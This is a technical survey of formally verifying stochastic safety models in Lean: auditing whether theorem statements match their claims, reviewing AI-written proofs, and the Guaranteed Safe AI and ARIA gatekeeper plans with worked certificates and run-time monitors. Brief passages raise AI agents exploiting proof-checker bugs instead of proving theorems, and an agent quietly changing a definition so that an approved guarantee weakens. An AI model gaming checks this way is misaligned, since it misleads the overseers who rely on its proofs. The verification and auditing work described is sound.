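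Even with Donsker's theorem, the user could not bound the error for the backlog. As the steps shrink, the drift per step must become an ever smaller fraction of the step size, as in the first row of the table, but the backlog's drift stays at 0.4 of a step. The theorem also covers only a fixed time interval and gives no rate of convergence.

The Komlós–Major–Tusnády theorem gives a rate by constructing the walk and the Brownian motion together so that they stay within a multiple of log *n* of each other for *n* steps. This bound is too coarse for rare events, because shifting the threshold by only 0.7 of a level nearly doubles the probability calculated from the diffusion. The right tool is a large-deviation theorem such as Cramér's, which uses the whole distribution of a step. Neither Coelho's library nor the Brownian motion project reports a proof of either theorem.

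*Constructive Probability* (Albanese, 2026) develops explicit error estimates for lattice models that approach a continuous limit, and lists which parts have machine-checked proofs. These estimates bound the error as the lattice becomes finer, but the backlog always changes by whole jobs, and its supermartingale certificate needs no limit theorem. A diffusion is the better starting point when the system is continuous, as with the fluid in the tank, and the model then needs no correction for step size.

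## Checking that a formal theorem says what its name claims

Coelho once described a version of Girsanov's theorem as producing a Brownian motion, although the Lean statement fixed only the joint distributions of the new process, which do not rule out jumps. The proof was correct, but a proof checker doesn't compare a theorem with its name or description, so the reader has to. The checks below start with the quickest.

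### Axioms

The command `#print axioms` reveals gaps left with `sorry` and any added axioms that a proof uses. Suppose a theorem bounds the chance that the stopped backlog reaches 10, and its proof uses Ville's inequality, which the author declared as an axiom instead of proving. The inequality appears in the list next to Lean's standard axioms, and the reader can ask for a proof.

The axiom list does not include hypotheses. If the author changes Ville's inequality from an axiom to a hypothesis of the theorem, it disappears from the list, but the author has proved no more than before. The reader therefore has to check the hypotheses as well.

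*FormalProofBench* (Ravi, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a set of 200 graduate-level problems for AI provers, rejects any proof that declares an axiom or a local instance. An instance supplies the structure Lean uses to interpret a symbol, such as the sigma-algebra that determines which sets are measurable. A new instance can therefore change what a statement means without changing its text.

### Hypotheses that no system satisfies

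Contradictory hypotheses, like those of Faber's regret theorem in Isabelle, imply any conclusion:

```
theorem backlog_safe (x : ℕ) (low : x < 3) (high : 10 ≤ x) :
    1 = 2 := by omega
```

No level is both below 3 and at least 10, so Lean accepts the proof, and `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual. The absurd conclusion makes the problem easy to notice here, but if the conclusion were that the backlog never overflows, the theorem would look like a useful result.

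One way to check whether a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other is to replace its conclusion with `False` and try to prove the new statement. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this automatically for every statement. It also drops each hypothesis in turn and searches for counterexamples at random. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checks whether the existing proof still compiles. A theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted this variant. A translation of its Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics had passed as faithful, but two of its hypotheses contradicted each other.

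To prove that a theorem's hypotheses are consistent, someone can give a witness, which is a specific system for which every hypothesis has been proved in Lean. Failing to find a contradiction does not prove consistency. The witness should be a system that the theorem is meant for. A backlog that never moves satisfies the hypotheses of many theorems, so a check that uses it could miss a condition that rules out every other backlog.

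### Default values

A queue that is equally likely to grow or shrink at each step has an infinite mean time to empty, but Lean's ordinary integral gives 0 for this mean. One can therefore prove in Lean that the queue takes at most 5 steps to empty on average, or prove any other positive upper bound. A positive lower bound would be false in Lean, so its author would soon notice the problem. Upper bounds on means, which safety proofs often use, therefore need either a proof of integrability or an integral that can be infinite.

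Lean similarly gives an infinite sum of real numbers the value 0 if it does not converge absolutely. This affects a sample problem of Ravi and colleagues, which asks for a proof that a non-negative, finitely additive set function with finite total mass is countably additive if it is continuous at the empty set. The Lean version omits the non-negativity condition, so the terms of the sum can have both signs, and the proof must also show that the sum converges absolutely. It does, because the hypotheses make the series converge in every order, which for a real series implies absolute convergence. The Lean theorem is therefore true and more general than the original.

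### "Almost surely" and "at all times"

These two lines differ only in the order of their quantifiers, where `∀ᵐ` means "for almost every":

```
∀ t, ∀ᵐ ω ∂P, X t ω < 10
∀ᵐ ω ∂P, ∀ t, X t ω < 10
```

Suppose a process always equals 3 except at one uniformly random time, when it equals 10. At each fixed time it almost surely equals 3, but it is false that it almost surely equals 3 at all times simultaneously. If the paths are right-continuous, an equation that holds almost surely at each time also holds almost surely at all times simultaneously, because it is enough to check the rational times. Coelho's versions of Itô's formula include both kinds of statement.

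In discrete time the two lines are equivalent, because a countable union of events with probability 0 has probability 0. This argument does not extend to bounds above 0. For example, the held backlog has a chance below 0.001 of being at 10 or above at each step, but it almost surely reaches 10 eventually. A safety statement must therefore put "for some *n*" inside the probability.

### Constructed or only assumed

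Suppose a library defines a "convergent chain" as a Markov chain together with a proof that its distribution converges. The theorem "every convergent chain converges" is then trivial, because it restates part of the definition. If the theorem is named "convergence to equilibrium", only a reader who looks up the definition will notice. Checking a theorem therefore includes reading every field of any structure its hypotheses mention.

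A theorem may also assert that an object exists without showing that it is the one the name suggests. Coelho's early version of Itô's formula, for example, did not specify its integrand. By martingale representation, every square-integrable random variable that has mean 0 and depends only on the Brownian path is the stochastic integral of some integrand. The statement therefore amounted to little more than a claim that a certain mean is 0.

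Sometimes authors assume an object's properties because nobody has built the object yet, as in 336 of the 450 graduate problems in StochBench. For instance, a problem could assume that a process has the mean square given by the Itô isometry and ask for its variance. Solving it would take some algebra but would not show that any such process exists. A high score on such problems shows that a prover can reason from the standard properties but doesn't show that it can prove them.

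Research papers also take results from the literature as hypotheses. *Iterated Graph Systems (I)* (Neroli, 2026) studies random walks on fractal graphs and their limits. Its Lean proofs, written by Harmonic's AI system Aristotle, contain no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but they assume quoted results, including the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality and Aldous's criterion, which is used to prove that processes converge. The theorem that the rescaled walks converge to a diffusion is not formalized. The solution of an open problem about percolation, a model of random connections, assumes no quoted results. Neroli publishes a table of what each part assumes, so readers can see which hypotheses remain to be proved. Mathlib already has a version of Azuma–Hoeffding, so a user could try to remove that hypothesis.

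### Coelho's audit

Coelho's audit of November 2026 classifies 766 of the library's 804 results as proved in full, 18 as restatements of a theorem from Mathlib or the Brownian motion package, and 20 as proving less than their names suggest. Those 20 are the eleven that assume their own conclusion, three that depend on an unproved step stated as a hypothesis, four that only partly cover pricing formulas for exotic options, and two that prove special cases. The audit describes what each entry leaves out.

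Automatic checks, which Coelho calls gates, enforce much of this:

- The build fails if any of 1,111 listed constants depends on an axiom beyond the three standard ones.
- Library files may not contain `sorry` or certain other shortcuts.
- A result with the status "full" may not assume a structure that contains unproved claims, and may not be true merely by definition.
- If a statement asserts only that some object exists, its description may not call that object an integral.
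- A result needs rechecking whenever its text, its imports or the version of Lean changes.

These gates did not catch a theorem whose assumptions no market satisfies. The theorem states that an option's price in a binomial tree with *n* steps tends to the Black–Scholes price as *n* grows. In each step the share price is multiplied or divided by exp(σ√(T/n)), where *T* is the time to maturity and σ measures how much the price fluctuates. The tree allows no riskless profit if the interest factor exp(rT/n) lies strictly between the factors for a fall and a rise. The theorem assumed this for every natural number *n*, including 0. Lean defines T/0 as 0, so at *n* = 0 all three factors equal 1 and the strict inequality fails.

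The third version of Coelho's paper had reported this theorem as checked from end to end. Someone found the error by reading the statement. Coelho changed the hypothesis to cover only *n* ≥ 1 and proved that the new hypothesis holds whenever |r|√T < σ, for example with an interest rate of 5 percent, a σ of 20 percent and a maturity of one year.

Coelho has several AI agents review every change to a proof to catch descriptions that overstate the result. They first compare each changed description with its Lean statement. For a theorem on risk measures, Coelho also keeps a separate statement that uses only Mathlib's definitions, together with a witness. A tool called comparator checks that the library proves exactly this statement.

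### When AI models write the Lean code

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), readers should test AI-generated code before relying on it, and in many cases nobody had yet done so systematically. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a count from the same post: for around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, the code proves one of the paper's corollaries instead. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader could easily assume that a paper that "comes with Lean code" has a formal proof of its main theorem.

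AI models also became good at finding bugs in proof checkers, which raised the worry that an agent might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports having seen no agent try this without being asked. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) describes how Claude, supervised by Breitner, wrote a new proof checker, con-leche, and proved it consistent. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and one command runs them all. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. The hypothesis takes only a line or two to state using Mathlib's definitions, but a theorem about a random process may depend on dozens of definitions, so checking its statement is a larger part of the work.

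### People, second formalizations and AI reviewers

*A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) argues that people must still establish what a formal statement means and examine the hypotheses of imported theorems. *EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean library for economics, shows reviewers the paper's statement next to the Lean one. It also includes a translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary notation, which an AI produces without access to the paper. The developers call this review the main bottleneck and found that most errors arise at this step, such as a Lean theorem that assumes a claim instead of proving it.

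Careful human review still misses mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 statements by hand over ten months and reviewed each in depth. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of them. For seven more, the audits found that the published theorem was false as stated because it omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one. One of these theorems, about random sums, needed the assumption that the mean of a supremum is positive and finite.

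Other projects use AI reviewers from the start. In *LeanMarathon* (2026), an AI reviewer compares each target theorem with its source before any agent begins a proof, because a wrong target would waste all the later work. *CausalSmith* (2026), a system for research on causal inference, requires the formal statement to be neither stronger nor weaker than the intended one. The set-function problem above would fail that requirement, although its Lean version implies the original.

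AI reviewers make many errors. Che and colleagues asked a language model to judge about 1,500 statements and found it right 84.5 percent of the time. It rejected 78 of the graduate-level statements, but only 40 of those rejections were correct. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), human reviewers judged that 16 of 74 statements rejected by the automatic criterion were faithful. The statements it accepted were almost always faithful.

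Another approach is to formalize the same claim twice, independently, and prove the two versions equivalent. This misses an error only if both versions contain it, which can happen when the original sentence is ambiguous. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) compares AI-written statements with a reference, but accepts only those that are equal to it by definition. That would be too strict for probability. For example, "the backlog reaches 10 at some step" and "the first time it reaches 10 is finite" describe the same event, but their equivalence needs a short proof. The project also tries to refute statements, and marks any with a counterexample as incorrect.

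Mechanical tests are the most reliable but find the fewest errors. In the study by Che and colleagues, they exposed 47 statements as unfaithful by finding counterexamples or contradictory hypotheses. Human labels disagreed on two of these, but the tests were right, because both statements are false at *n* = 0. The tests caught only 5 to 8 percent of the unfaithful statements. Most of the others were true and consistent but expressed something other than the original claim, so only a comparison with that claim reveals the error.

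It therefore makes sense to run the mechanical tests first, since they take little effort and are rarely wrong, and then an AI audit, which can find mistakes that people have missed. A person who knows the intended claim should read the final statement. For a research paper, that is usually the author, and for a queue, it is the operator, who knows whether an empty queue stops or keeps running. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives instructions for mathematicians who want to verify their own papers with an AI model.

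The approval is valid only while the definitions stay the same. If an AI agent changes the definition of "overflow" from 10 jobs to 100, the theorem's text stays the same and its proof may still work, but the guarantee is much weaker. ProofPatch records the statement and every definition it depends on, and requires a new review if any of them changes in meaning. Che and colleagues tested this on 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, with 12,898 simulated approvals. Of these, 118 needed a new review, and comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of them.

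## Assembling a stochastic model for a safety proof and finding what is missing

A theorem that passes all these checks still applies only to the model in its statement. Some AI safety researchers want to rely on such theorems for systems much harder to model than a queue, and the dispute over their plans is mostly about the models.

### What proponents ask of a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that an AI system should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system's surroundings respond to its outputs. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

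The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the possibilities where it can't be exact. It must handle both Bayesian uncertainty, which assigns probabilities to the possible models, and Knightian uncertainty, which gives only a set of possibilities. The proposal ranks world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is level 1, a set of causal models that experts have fully audited is level 3, and a model with a proof that it soundly abstracts the laws of physics is level 4.

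ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, has run a programme on these ideas since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director explains that ARIA stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI for the task because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the skills anyway.

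*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised thesis for the programme from May 2026, moves £18 million from that work to tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the proofs are about programs and there is less of the physical world to model. The theory teams still aim more broadly to represent systems that mix continuous, random and unpredictable behaviour, with both kinds of uncertainty. The programme ends in late 2027.

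### The sceptics' reply

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the three-part scheme still requires someone to show that the world model matches reality, and would rather spend that effort on listing the dangers directly. For example, one proposal would require DNA synthesis machines to produce a proof that their output is safe for humans, but a model that could support such a proof would need far more biology than anyone knows.

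Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules, and that a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Neither objection rules out a proof about a simple, well-measured system, so it is more useful to ask what we can still prove as the model becomes less certain.

### One proof from start to finish

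Suppose *x* is the difference between a tank's temperature and its target. At each step a controller removes a tenth of the difference and a standard normal disturbance *w* is added, so the next value is 0.9x + w. The difference starts at 0 and must stay strictly between −20 and 20 for 100 steps.

The N-step rule for certificates needs a function *V* whose mean rises by at most some *c* per step. For V(x) = x²,

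PV(x) = (0.9x)² + 1 = 0.81x² + 1,

so *c* = 1. Since *V* is 0 at the start and 400 at the limit, the chance of failure is at most 100/400 = 0.25.

The function V(x) = exp(x²/20) grows faster and does much better. Completing the square in the normal density gives

E[exp((m + w)²/20)] = exp(m²/18) / √0.9,

and therefore PV(x) is about 1.0541 exp(0.045x²). Write *s* for exp(0.045x²), which is at least 1. Then V(x) is s^(10/9), and by Bernoulli's inequality this is at least 1 + (10/9)(s − 1). It follows that PV − V is at most 0.0541. The bound on failure is (1 + 5.41)/e²⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

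The usual proof of the N-step rule uses a supermartingale, but Mathlib states Doob's maximal inequality for non-negative submartingales. The proof can use that version directly, because *V* rises by at most *c* on average from every state, even beyond the limit. Let

Yₙ = V(Xₙ) + Σ_{k<n} (V(X_k) + c − PV(X_k)).

Every term in the sum is non-negative, so Yₙ is at least V(Xₙ). Given the past, the mean of *Y* rises by exactly *c* per step, so *Y* is a submartingale with mean V(0) + 100c at step 100. The maximal inequality then gives the bound. For V(x) = x², Yₙ is Xₙ² + 0.19(X₀² + … + Xₙ₋₁²).

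| Step of the proof | Theorem or definition | Where |
|---|---|---|
| a measure on infinite temperature histories | Ionescu-Tulcea theorem | Mathlib |
| conditional means as integrals against a kernel | `condExpKernel` | Mathlib |
| the formulas for PV | variance of a normal variable, Gaussian integral | Mathlib, plus the algebra above |
| *Y* is a submartingale | definition of a submartingale | Mathlib |
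| the bound for all 100 steps | Doob's maximal inequality | Mathlib |

The user must also prove that each V(Xₙ) is integrable, which follows by induction from the one-step inequality. The final bound can be computed without floating-point arithmetic. The factor 1/√0.9 is below 1.0541 because 1.0541² × 0.9 exceeds 1, and *e*²⁰ exceeds 4.8 × 10⁸ because *e* exceeds 2.718. Lean can check both comparisons with fractions, and they give a bound of 1.4 × 10⁻⁸.

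The true probability is much smaller. Each Xₙ is normal with variance below 5.27, so summing the probabilities over the 100 steps gives at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. This calculation needs the exact distribution at every step, which a certificate does not.

### Unknown parameters and sets of distributions

If the true coefficient is 0.95, the exponential certificate fails. The mean of *V* after one step becomes 1.0541 exp(0.05014x²), which grows faster than *V*. Near the limit, the mean rises by more than 50 million per step, and the bound for 100 steps exceeds 1. The flatter function exp(x²/25) still works. Its mean rises by at most 0.064 per step, which gives a bound of about 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the same 100 steps.

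This second certificate covers every coefficient between −0.95 and 0.95, because PV(x) increases with the coefficient's absolute value. The coefficient may change at each step, as long as it depends only on the past. Mathlib's trajectory measure already allows this, so the Lean proof needs no new theory for this kind of Knightian uncertainty.

The certificate x² is weaker but covers far more models. It gives a bound of 0.25 for every coefficient between −1 and 1 and any noise with mean 0 and variance at most 1 given the past. An exponential certificate depends on the tails of the noise, and its mean after one step is infinite if large disturbances follow a power law.

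For systems with discrete states, *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes interval models, which give a range for each transition probability. The mean of a certificate is linear in these probabilities, so checking the extreme cases is enough. Hölzl's decision processes in Isabelle already attach a set of distributions to each state.

A Bayesian user can make the coefficient part of the state, draw it once and keep it fixed. The failure probability is then an average over the possible coefficients. Suppose the user gives 99 percent probability to coefficients within ±0.95 and 1 percent to those between 0.95 and 1. The bound is about 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and nearly all of it comes from the coefficients between 0.95 and 1. The sceptics are right that a bound of 10⁻⁸ is of little use to someone who is only 99 percent sure of the model.

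Ammann also wants monitors that check at run time whether observations still fit a system's model. Ville's inequality provides one here. Let *r* be the new temperature difference minus 0.9x, and multiply together the factors exp(0.05xr − 0.00125x²) from all the steps. Each factor is the likelihood of the observation under the coefficient 0.95 divided by its likelihood under 0.9. If 0.9 is right, the product is a martingale that starts at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 0.01. If 0.95 is right, the product's logarithm rises by about 0.013 per step in the long run, so the product takes roughly 360 steps to reach 100 and raise an alarm. The monitor would therefore usually miss this error, which breaks the certificate, within the 100 steps of the proof.

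### Partial observation

Suppose the difference *x* would grow to 1.2x in one step without control, and the controller subtracts 0.3 times a thermometer reading of *x*. If the reading has an independent standard normal error *v*, the next value is 0.9x + w − 0.3v. The noise now has variance 1.09, and the two bounds become 0.27 and 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The temperature is still a Markov chain, so the same theorems apply. If the controller keeps a running estimate of *x*, the state consists of *x* and the estimate, so the certificate has two variables, but the proof doesn't require the estimate to be accurate.

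If the safety statement depends on the readings so far, as in "given these readings, the chance that *x* is now above 15 is below 0.01", the proof requires filtering, which computes the distribution of the hidden state from those readings. Mathlib already defines this conditional distribution.

To calculate the conditional distribution of *x* given the readings, the user needs a recursion, which for this tank is the Kalman filter. If the variance of *x* given the readings so far is *p*, it grows to q = 1.44p + 1 during the next step and shrinks to q/(q + 1) after the next reading. The variance after each reading settles at about 0.66, so the filter eventually locates *x* to within 1.6 with probability 0.95. A Lean user would have to prove that this calculation gives the conditional distribution that Mathlib defines.

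### Random jumps between modes

A stochastic hybrid system has a discrete mode that changes at random times and a continuous state that follows a differential equation in each mode. SHSLib is a Lean package for such systems. Reservoir's *SHSLib* (2026) dates version 2.0.0 to 15 July 2026. The package description there listed four modules that month. By November it listed 404 modules, with no `sorry` and no added axioms.

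Its central object is the extended generator, which gives the average rate of change of a function of the mode and the state. Suppose a cooler breaks down at a rate of 0.01 per minute, and repairs take 2 minutes on average. While it works, the excess temperature *x* falls at a rate of 0.1x per minute. While it is broken, *x* rises by 1 per minute. For a function *V*, the generator in the working mode is

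−0.1x V′(working, x) + 0.01 (V(broken, x) − V(working, x)).

We define *V* as exp(0.4x) in the broken mode and 0.2 exp(0.4x) in the working mode. Its expected rate of change is 0 while the cooler is broken and at most 0.008 per minute while it works. To bound the chance of reaching 20, we add a third mode that the system enters at 20 and never leaves, where *V* is e⁸, or about 2,981. By Dynkin's formula, which integrates the generator over time, the mean of *V* after a day is at most 0.2 + 1,440 × 0.008 = 11.72. Markov's inequality then bounds the chance of overheating within a day by 0.004.

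SHSLib contains Dynkin's formula for several classes of hybrid system, including ones with forced jumps at a boundary. A user would have to show that the cooler belongs to one of these classes. The package also documents errors in published sources. For example, it contains proofs that a growth bound published by Hespanha, who introduced this model, is false as printed and that a corrected version holds.

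Some systems have random delays that are not exponentially distributed. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (Labbadi, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) embeds a language for discrete-event simulations in Lean. The tool, Leonides, has a machine-checked soundness proof and covers queues with timeouts and retries. It can prove that a queue almost surely empties and bound the mean time this takes, but its rules do not bound the chance of an overflow.

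*An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (Neves, Proença and Souza, 2025) offers an interpreter instead. In one example, a car follows another and may adjust its speed only after random waits. Because a wait can be arbitrarily long, no braking rule is completely safe. The interpreter estimates the chance of a crash from 50 runs. Even if none of them crashed, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the chance is below 6 percent.

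### Continuous time, exit times and state-dependent noise

Suppose the disturbances are continuous and grow with the temperature difference:

dX = −0.1X dt + √(1 + 0.1X²) dB.

The mean of X² changes at the rate 1 − 0.1X², which is at most 1, so the chance of reaching 20 within 100 units of time is again at most 0.25. No exponential certificate can lower this bound to 10⁻⁸. In the long run, the density of *X* falls only as the inverse fourth power of the distance from 0, and *X* is beyond 20 about 0.16 percent of the time.

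SHSLib contains a proof that equations of this type have exactly one solution on every time horizon when the coefficients are Lipschitz and grow at most linearly. It also includes Dynkin's formula for the solutions. Its exit probabilities apply to the fluid level that replaced the stopped backlog. Starting from 3, the fluid level reaches 10 before 0 with probability 0.0012.

*A Hoare Logic for Continuous-Time Stochastic Processes* (Imada and Hsu, 2026) avoids stochastic calculus. A Hoare logic is a set of rules for proving that if one condition holds before a program runs, another holds afterwards. The programs in this paper advance time by a small step dt and move a variable up or down by √dt with equal probability. The meaning of a program is the set of all limits of its output distribution as dt tends to 0. If a property holds for every small dt, the Transfer rule lets one conclude that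 it holds for all these limits.

Some properties fail in the limit. A variable equal to 10 − dt has probability 0 of being at least 10, but its limit is exactly 10. Imada and Hsu therefore restrict the rule to a class of assertions that they prove safe. They verify 21 properties of ten processes, including one that reflects at its boundaries. In another, a system polls every 5 seconds, and each poll causes a permanent error with probability 0.01. The logic bounds the probability of an error within *T* seconds by 0.002*T*, which gives 0.198 at 99 seconds. The exact value is 0.174.

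Imada and Hsu list soundness theorems among their contributions but no mechanised proofs, so the rules appear to have only pen-and-paper proofs. A Lean user could not import these bounds and would have to prove them another way.

### Random fields

A tank's temperature also varies from place to place. Suppose it is divided into 1,000 cells, and each cell's temperature moves to 0.9 times an average of its own and its neighbours' temperatures, plus standard normal noise. If the averaging weights are symmetric, the sum of exp(x²/20) over the cells is a certificate, because this function is convex. It bounds the chance that any cell reaches 20 by 1,000 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The bound holds even if the noise in different cells is dependent.

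The bound grows with the number of cells, so it does not cover the limit of ever finer grids. That limit is a stochastic partial differential equation, in which the noise varies over space and time. In the standard model, the noise in a cell gets stronger as the cell shrinks, and for heat flow in two or more dimensions the solution is not an ordinary function.

Part of the groundwork exists in Lean, where the continuity theorem of Degenne and colleagues allows processes indexed by points in space. Ammann's programme needs models whose state spaces are countable unions of compact sets. The square-integrable temperature profiles form such a space only under the weak topology, so the topology must be chosen carefully.

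### A learned controller

Suppose a neural network *u* replaces the rule −0.3x. The old certificates still apply if, for every *x* between −20 and 20,

|1.2x + u(x)| ≤ 0.9|x| + 0.1.

If the proof freezes the temperature once it reaches the limit, the extra 0.1 raises the two bounds only to 0.263 and 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. A network of this kind with one input and the common ReLU activation is piecewise linear, so it is enough to check the inequality at the breakpoints and at 0 and ±20. With many inputs, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Abate trains the network and its certificate together, using the same loop of learner and verifier as other neural certificates.

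Hatfield-Dodds considers this hopeless for a model with billions of weights, and adds that a proof about real numbers doesn't apply to a network that runs in floating-point arithmetic. The allowance of 0.1 can absorb rounding errors if someone proves a bound on them.

A simpler design uses a short program to check each output against the inequality and substitute −0.3*x* if the output violates it. The bound then holds whatever the network does, provided that the program and its measurement of *x* are correct. Ammann's plans include controllers of this type, with a monitor and a backup.

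Simulation results also need error bounds, and Albanese insists that a computed number without one is not a claim. SHSLib proves that the Euler–Maruyama method, which simulates a stochastic differential equation in small steps, has an error proportional to the square root of the step size. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many steps. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, so a computer's rounding errors need a separate bound.

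### Theorems still to be formalized

As of November 2026, SHSLib's description lists nothing on the first three topics below, though another package may cover them. The fourth is a pen-and-paper result by Imada and Hsu.

| Theorem wanted | What it would allow | Nearest formal result |
|---|---|---|
| correctness of a recursive filter | safety statements that depend on sensor readings | conditional distributions in Mathlib |
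| confidence sets for an unknown coefficient, from one run of the system | a set of models that shrinks as data arrive | Ville's inequality and concentration bounds |
| existence of solutions to stochastic partial differential equations | bounds that don't depend on a grid | random fields with continuous paths |
| soundness of the Transfer rule | program-style proofs about diffusions | Bøving and Matheja's rules for discrete programs |

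The Kalman filter is probably the easiest of these, because the linear case needs only calculations with normal distributions. For the coefficient, the likelihood-ratio monitor is a start. The user can run one monitor for each candidate value and discard a value when its monitor reaches 100. With probability at least 0.99, the true coefficient is never discarded. The user would then have to prove that the remaining values lie in the range the certificate covers.
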